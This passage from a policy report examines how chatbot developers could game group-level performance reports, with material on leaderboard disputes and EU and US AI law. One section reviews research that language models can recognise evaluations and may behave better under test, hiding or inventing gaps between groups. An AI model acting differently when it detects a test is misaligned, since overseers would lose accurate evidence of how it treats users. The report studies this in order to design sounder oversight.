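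Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. The site's operator, LMArena, disputed much of the paper in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for. It estimated the advantage from private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the advantage would vanish as new users voted. It also pointed out that the tuning experiment used a fixed set of questions and an AI judge instead of human votes.

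New votes correct a lucky score, as LMArena says, but they do not correct a score that a developer earned by building a special version for the leaderboard. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clear that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then added the publicly released version as a separate entry.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), if a developer tested a model anonymously, the model's score remains preliminary until enough people have voted on it after release. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that it officially listed only 47 and had quietly stopped showing 205. Developers may still test several unnamed versions, see the results privately and withdraw a version. A later policy,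 *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, also allows this. Neither policy adopts the researchers' main proposals, which were to publish every score permanently and to cap private versions at, for example, three at a time.

The leaderboard is now a business valued at $1.7 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). It also depends on developers to supply models, so a regulator should hesitate to leave official testing to it.

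### Choosing or merging groups

A chatbot developer could hide a poor result more easily than a school could. Suppose a model answers 80% of 900 Vietnamese questions acceptably but only 50% of 100 Khmer ones. The developer could combine them and report 77% for "Southeast Asian languages". A developer that guesses its users' demographic groups could also move people between groups by adjusting the cutoff for its guesses, much as the California schools moved pupils.

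A regulator can counter such gaming with a fixed list of groups whose definitions the firm cannot change after seeing the results. For languages, it could also drop the minimum group size, because a tester can write more questions in a language such as Khmer. For groups of people, it could combine several years' results until a group is large enough to report.

If the list of groups is fixed, firms know where to concentrate their effort. When researchers tuned a small Polish model on the groups it fitted worst, for example, a different group became the worst served. The regulator could test a few unlisted groups each year and name them only afterwards. That would protect some unlisted groups, but not all of them, and results would be hard to compare from year to year because the groups would differ.

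### Picking the kindest metric

Suppose graders score answers from 1 to 5, and the average is 4.5 in English and 3.4 in Khmer. If 95% of answers in each language score at least 3, a developer can call those answers "acceptable", report only their share, and show no gap.

Choosing among repeated tests has a similar effect. If a group's score has a standard error of 5 points and the developer runs the test ten times on fresh samples, the best result will on average be almost 8 points too high. The developer can publish that result unaltered and withhold the other nine, much as some New York employers withheld whole audits.

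The regulator can set the metric, make firms register each test before they run it, and publish every registered result, but a firm could still run the test privately first and register only when it expected to do well. Arena's operator could see how many versions Meta had submitted, but nobody outside a company sees its internal tests. The safest approach is for the regulator or an independent tester to run the official test once per release.

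People also direct their effort toward what a fixed metric rewards. Gilraine cites several studies in which schools concentrated on pupils close to the pass mark, although in his own data the largest gains went to low achievers in the early grades. A developer judged by the share of answers scoring at least 3 could work on answers that score just below 3 and neglect the worst ones. Publishing the full distribution of scores would reveal this, but it would make the report longer.

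### Tuning to a known panel

If the same people rate a model every year, its developer can learn what they like and tune the model to it. The Decoder reported that LMArena's operator has defended tuning to the preferences of millions of people as a good thing. Such tuning is harmless when the panel resembles the group, but the people who rate models can be unusual. In a published sample of 33,000 Arena conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer.

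An independent body should therefore recruit the panel, replace its members regularly and keep the questions secret. The questions do not stay secret for long, however, because a developer that runs its model on its own servers receives every question a tester sends. Users also repeat questions, and 7.3% of the Arena prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. New questions reduce the problem but make it harder to compare results from year to year. Panel members from small groups are also difficult to replace because there are few people to recruit.

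### Models that recognise a test

Hidden questions do not help if a model can tell it is being tested and behaves better than usual. Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models can often recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) replicated the finding on 37 open models and warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models. A simple classifier that read this activity could separate test prompts from ordinary ones with a ranking score above 0.7, compared with 0.5 for guessing. This shows that the models hold information about whether a prompt is a test, but not that they act on it. A model might recognise tests more easily in one language than in another. If it then behaved unusually well in the first language, a report by group could show a gap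 that ordinary users don't experience, or hide one that they do.

Rewording test questions may make it harder for small models to recognise that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) studied models with fewer than 14 billion parameters and found that the smaller ones responded mainly to a few telltale phrases. Models near 12 billion parameters reasoned more about whether they were in a test and had memorised more benchmarks, so removing a few phrases would probably not stop the much larger models behind commercial chatbots from recognising a test. Messages that volunteers wrote for their own purposes should be harder to recognise as test questions, but collecting them raises privacy problems.

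A regulator could also measure how easily models recognise its test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) offers a tool for this, but also shows how fragile such measurements are. To see if a model can spot a test, researchers compare test conversations with ordinary ones, and the choice of model that produced the ordinary ones accounted for 11.25% of the variation in results. That choice could also change which model ranked best at spotting tests. Instructions that worked well for measuring one model did little better than chance on others. A low score might therefore mean that the test is realistic or that the researchers gave the model the wrong instructions.

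### Replacing people with simulated raters

A developer can ask a language model to judge answers as a member of a group would. This is cheap and works for some purposes. Singh and colleagues used GPT-4o in place of voters on a set of prompts. Model rankings on that set had a 98.6% correlation with the rankings from Arena's human votes.

That correlation is for voters as a whole, so it cannot show whether a simulated Khmer speaker judges like a real one. In the earlier example of pooled preferences, the model matched 70% of group A's choices and 10% of group B's. If simulated members of both groups chose as A does, the report would give 70% for each group and hide the 60-point gap. This is a realistic concern because some models gave almost the same answer for every nationality after training on survey data.

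The remedy is an independent panel of real people, with simulated ratings allowed only as a supplement. Firms should state how many ratings came from a model and how often that model agreed with people in each group. If the true agreement is around 80%, about 250 independent human judgements per group would measure it to within 5 percentage points. That is affordable for a dozen languages, but much less affordable for hundreds of combinations of age, sex and ethnicity. Raters paid by the task may also use chatbots to answer, so the independent body would have to check for that.

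### Lowering the best group's result

A rule that rewards small gaps gives a developer a reason to make its model worse. For example, a model might start with agreement rates of 80% for group A and 60% for group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Worse for A | 62% | 60% | 2 points |
| Better for both | 90% | 68% | 22 points |

The second model cuts the gap from 20 points to 2, but only because group A loses 18 points. Group B gets the same quality as before. The third model is better for everyone but has the largest gap, so a regulator that looked only at gaps would rank it last.

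No Child Left Behind mostly avoided this problem because it set a pass rate for every group to reach. In North Carolina in 2003, for example, 74.6% of each group had to pass, so a school gained nothing by teaching its best group badly.

In Gilraine's simulations, rewarding schools for pupils' progress since entering the school, instead of for reaching a fixed level, raised average scores by 0.25 standard deviations but widened the gap between Black and white pupils by a fifth. When he increased the reward for Black pupils' success, the gap returned to its level under No Child Left Behind and the average was still 0.24 standard deviations higher. Similarly, giving chatbot developers extra credit for improving results for the worst-served group would encourage them to help that group without giving them a reason to harm the others.

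Firms should therefore publish each group's absolute result beside the gap, along with the previous version's results. A fall from 80% to 62% would then be obvious, and readers could see which groups gained or lost. A fall would not always be a sign of gaming, since a change that greatly helps one language may slightly harm another.

Absolute results can also mislead, because an easier test raises every group's score. The tester can check for this by giving the new questions to the old model too, if the developer still makes it available.

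## What AI laws now require for language models

The European Union's AI Act does not require developers of general chatbots to report how well their products work for each population group. It does require some results by group for "high-risk" AI, such as software that screens job applicants, but not before December 2027. In the United States, a bill in the House of Representatives would make developers name the languages their models support and publish benchmark results, but it would not require a result for each language.

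The European clauses on groups concern a system's performance, which the *EU AI Act* (2024) defines as its ability to achieve its intended purpose. This definition covers correct and useful answers but would not obviously cover how well the answers fit a group's preferences or opinions.

### Results by group for high-risk systems

Most of the Act's duties fall on the provider, the company that offers an AI system or model under its own name. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to give deployers instructions that describe, "when appropriate, its performance regarding specific persons or groups of persons" on whom the provider intends it to be used. Annex IV requires technical documentation for the authorities, including "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups of persons", the metrics for "potentially discriminatory impacts", and signed and dated test reports.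 Providers must include each item in the annex only "as applicable to the relevant AI system".

The authorities seem to have a stronger claim to these figures than buyers do. Because buyers are owed them only "when appropriate", a maker of exam-marking software could decide that schools don't need results by pupils' first language. It would be harder for the maker to argue to the authorities that accuracy for groups is not "applicable" to software that marks people's exams.

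Neither provision specifies the groups, the metric or a minimum group size. Annex IV does require the provider to justify its metrics and identify the system's version, which many of New York's hiring audits failed to do. But the documents go to deployers and authorities, so a rejected job applicant would not see them.

In *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2025) attributes much of the uncertainty to the Act's use of general principles for a very wide range of systems. He recommends common metrics, test procedures and test data for each field, and suggests that providers base their instructions on model cards. The think tank that published the paper received support for the project from Amazon, Microsoft and others.

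Schnurr also proposes that a system should be at least as accurate as the average person doing the same task, or as a better non-AI tool if one is in common use. A standard based on overall accuracy would not protect small groups. Suppose human markers grade 80% of essays correctly, whoever wrote them. A system grades 90% correctly for native speakers but only 60% for other pupils, who write a tenth of the essays. Its overall accuracy is 87%, so it meets the standard, although the other pupils would do better with a human marker. Schnurr mentions risks to subgroups only as a fallback for tasks where accepted metrics can't measure accuracy.

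### When a language model counts as high-risk

A language model is not high-risk in itself, but a system built on one can be if it is part of a product that EU safety law regulates, such as a medical device, or if its provider intends it for use in certain areas. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists these areas, including education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice.

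The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use that the provider states in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. A chatbot sold for general questions is therefore not a high-risk system, even if some managers use it to compare job applicants. If another company sells a CV-ranking tool built on the same model, that tool is high-risk, and the company must document its accuracy for different groups. An employer that turns a general chatbot into a CV-ranking tool can also take on the provider's duties. The Commission's guidance on the phrase "intended to be used", in *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), was still a draft in May 2026.

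For the CV-ranking tool, the relevant groups are groups of applicants, because the clauses concern the people on whom the system is used. The clauses arguably do not cover the system's users, such as a recruiter who gets worse summaries because she writes in Greek, although most complaints about chatbots are of this kind.

A provider can also exempt a system whose use is on the list by deciding that the system poses no significant risk. New York gives employers similar discretion, but the provider must write down its reasoning before sale and register the system in an EU database. Outsiders should therefore be able to count the providers that claim an exemption, which nobody could do in New York.

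### The rules for models behind chatbots

Separate rules, already in force, cover general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and include the models behind the main chatbots. Article 53 requires providers to document how they trained and tested each model and to give this documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. They must also adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content and give information about the model to companies that build on it.

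The Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI* reproduces the list of what the documentation must contain. The item closest to results by group is a description of "methods to detect identifiable biases, where applicable". This item concerns the training data, and a developer could describe its method without reporting what it found. Providers of the most advanced models must also supply evaluation results, but they need not break them down by group or language. Annex XII, which lists the information providers must give to companies that build on their models, requires neither evaluation results nor a list of supported languages.

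The maker of the CV-ranking tool must document accuracy for groups of applicants, but the developer of the underlying model may never have tested it by group. Article 53 entitles the toolmaker to enough information to understand the model's limitations and meet its own duties. Model developers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice also promise to answer requests for this information, normally within 14 days. Large customers might obtain some results by group this way, but the developer can protect its trade secrets and may not have calculated those results.

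Developers can voluntarily sign the Code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) commits signatories to keep old versions of a model's documentation for ten years after release. This would help anyone who can see the documentation compare one version with the next. But the chapter only encourages signatories to consider publishing any of this documentation.

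A second chapter covers safety and security for the most advanced models. Its chairs assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the four risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
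- loss of control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation.

Signatories must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that an appendix lists "discriminatory bias" among the model tendencies that can create such risks. A signatory should therefore consider bias, but it can do so without publishing or even calculating results by group.

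The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) objected during drafting that the Code had moved discrimination to a list of optional risks. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) attributes the move to a narrow reading of the Act, under which a systemic risk must result from the capabilities of the most advanced models. Poor answers in Maltese would not qualify under that reading if weaker models also give them. CDT points out that the Act's preamble mentions harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risks.

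The drafters had a reasonable legal basis, however. The Act defines systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and a definition normally outweighs an example in the preamble. Even a better-drafted Code, then, probably could not have required results by group on the ground of systemic risk.

### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The duties on high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect six days earlier, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The official reason is that the technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready, which would have made compliance more expensive than expected.

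The delay also widens an exemption for older systems. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a listed system that is on the market before December 2027 is exempt from the duties unless its provider substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private company could therefore keep using an old hiring tool indefinitely without documentation of its accuracy by group. Makers of tools based on language models will probably find it harder to keep the exemption, since they often replace the underlying model, and a new model could well count as a substantial modification.

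The delay means that regulators interested in group results will get little evidence from Europe about the high-risk clauses before 2028. Nobody yet knows how providers will interpret "when appropriate" or which groups they will choose.

### Permission to use sensitive data

Testing by ethnicity, religion, political opinion, health or sexual orientation requires data that EU privacy law generally forbids companies to process. The original AI Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems, to let them detect and correct bias. The 2026 law moved this exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to providers of other AI systems and models, including developers of general chatbots.

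Sex, age, nationality and language are not specially protected data, so developers never needed this exception to test by those traits, though ordinary privacy rules apply.

The exception covers only processing that is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. The developer must also meet all of these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
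- Technical limits prevent reuse, and the developer protects the data with up-to-date methods, such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the developer keeps a record of it.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The developer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why nothing else would have worked.

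For a general chatbot, the suspected bias must also be likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. A test of whether patients from one ethnic group get worse medical advice should qualify, but a study of whether Catholics like longer answers than Muslims do probably would not.

The first condition may be stricter than it seems. If a developer can find a racial gap by sending the same message under different invented names, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT, it will struggle to show that it needs to know real users' ethnicity. It has a better case if it wants to study how people from each group write and what they ask.

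The European data protection authorities had urged lawmakers to keep the strict-necessity test, as the National Law Review reported. The final text kept it.

Article 4a removes a legal obstacle, but a chatbot company would still have to ask users for their religion or ethnicity, or guess it. The ban on access by other parties is also hard to reconcile with the proposal by Raman and colleagues that companies share demographic data with auditors. A company could presumably publish group averages, but an auditor would need another legal basis to recalculate them from the labelled conversations. The deletion rule makes comparisons over time harder, since a company that has corrected a bias must delete the data it would need to repeat the same test on its next model.

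An independent body that ran the official tests could not rely on Article 4a either, unless it was a provider or deployer. It could instead test volunteers who explicitly consent to the use of their data. A developer that does the same may not need Article 4a. The new exception in Article 4a matters most for tests on existing users who never volunteered, which are also the tests that intrude most on privacy.

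Article 4a also does not require anyone to look for bias. A developer of a general chatbot can therefore avoid learning about a gap between groups by not testing for one.

### The American transparency bill

Representative Don Beyer's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), a House bill from March, would require the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to write disclosure rules for large AI models within a year. The rules would cover companies whose models have over 10 million monthly users or downloads, used more than $10^{26}$ operations in training, or perform well at tasks that could endanger security, civil rights or public health. Fully open-source models would be exempt.

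Three of the required items are relevant to group results. A developer would have to describe its training data, including the types of demographic and language information it contains, and list the languages the model supports. It would also have to report performance on public or industry-standard benchmarks, including the model's precautions on sensitive subjects such as health, elections and hiring.

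None of these items requires developers to report performance by group. A developer could list Khmer as a supported language and publish only English benchmark scores. The bill mentions "vulnerable populations, including minors and seniors" as a subject on which a model might give harmful information, so a developer could describe how its model handles questions about elderly people without testing how well it serves elderly users.

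In other respects the bill would suit reporting by language. It would put the information on a central FTC website in a format that software can read, so outsiders could compare companies. It would let a company redact information to protect cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal law, but it has no general exemption for trade secrets.

The smallest useful amendment would add a few words requiring benchmark results "for each language" on the developer's own list of supported languages. The FTC might be able to require this without an amendment, because the bill lets it specify how companies present the information. Either change would give developers some reason to shorten their lists, but a user who speaks a missing language would at least know that the company made no promise about it. The FTC would also need to set the tests, because the bill would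 still let companies run their own benchmarks.

### State laws and presidential orders

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) deals mainly with catastrophic risks. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the law lets developers design their own risk management, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the power to check it. The law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

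SB 53 already requires developers of the most advanced models to publish the languages that each new model supports, so California could add results by language to an existing disclosure. The verification that the Carnegie report recommends would also help, because public bodies that can check a company's claims about cyberattacks could also repeat a safety test in Spanish or Vietnamese. But the Carnegie report concludes that California still needs to get better at evaluating models, and any new duty would take the same experts' time away from catastrophic risks.

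In 2024, Colorado passed a law against "algorithmic discrimination" in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. In its original form, the law required companies to assess the systems that make these decisions, but it generally exempted question-answering chatbots whose terms of use forbade discriminatory or harmful content. Like the EU's high-risk rules, it would have produced little information about how general chatbots serve different groups.

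President Trump's December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In it, Trump criticised Colorado's law in particular, arguing that avoiding different effects on protected groups might force models to give false answers. The order cannot repeal a state law, but the threat of a federal lawsuit could discourage states from requiring developers to report results by race or sex. A rule that covered only accuracy in each language would be less open to this criticism, because developers would comply by making more answers correct.

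An earlier order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025), told federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". A developer might cite results by political group as evidence of neutrality, for example by showing that conservatives and liberals find its model's answers equally fair. The order also treats some adjustments for race and sex as ideological distortion. A company that sells to the government might therefore hesitate to publish a gap in alignment quality between racial groups and say it had tuned its model to close it.

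### The smallest change to EU law

The Commission could add results by language to the European rules without a new act of Parliament, because Article 53 lets it amend Annexes XI and XII "in light of evolving technological developments". A new item in Annex XI could require providers to report evaluation results, with the number of test cases, for each official EU language they say their model supports. The Digital Services Act already uses the same list of languages for moderation.

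The Commission can use this power to change only non-essential parts of the law, and the Parliament and the national governments can object. Opponents would probably argue that reporting by language is a policy choice unrelated to technological developments. The Commission could reply that companies now sell one model in dozens of languages and that safety tests have found differences between those languages. Its case would be weaker for reporting by ethnicity or religion, which would also require companies to collect sensitive data.

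An amended Annex XI would put the figures in a confidential file that the AI Office could request. Adding them to Annex XII would also give them to companies that build on the model. Article 53 itself would have to change to require publication or to end its exemption for open-source models that pose no systemic risk. Several widely used Chinese models are free to download, so that exemption could leave large gaps in a comparison of models.

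The annexes also cover the model rather than the finished chatbot people use, which has its own filters and instructions. Tests of the model alone could have missed that Copilot's filter blocked election questions unevenly. The 2026 law gives the AI Office sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, so one regulator could oversee tests of both. But lawmakers would probably have to add a new duty to the Act to make companies report results for the finished chatbot.
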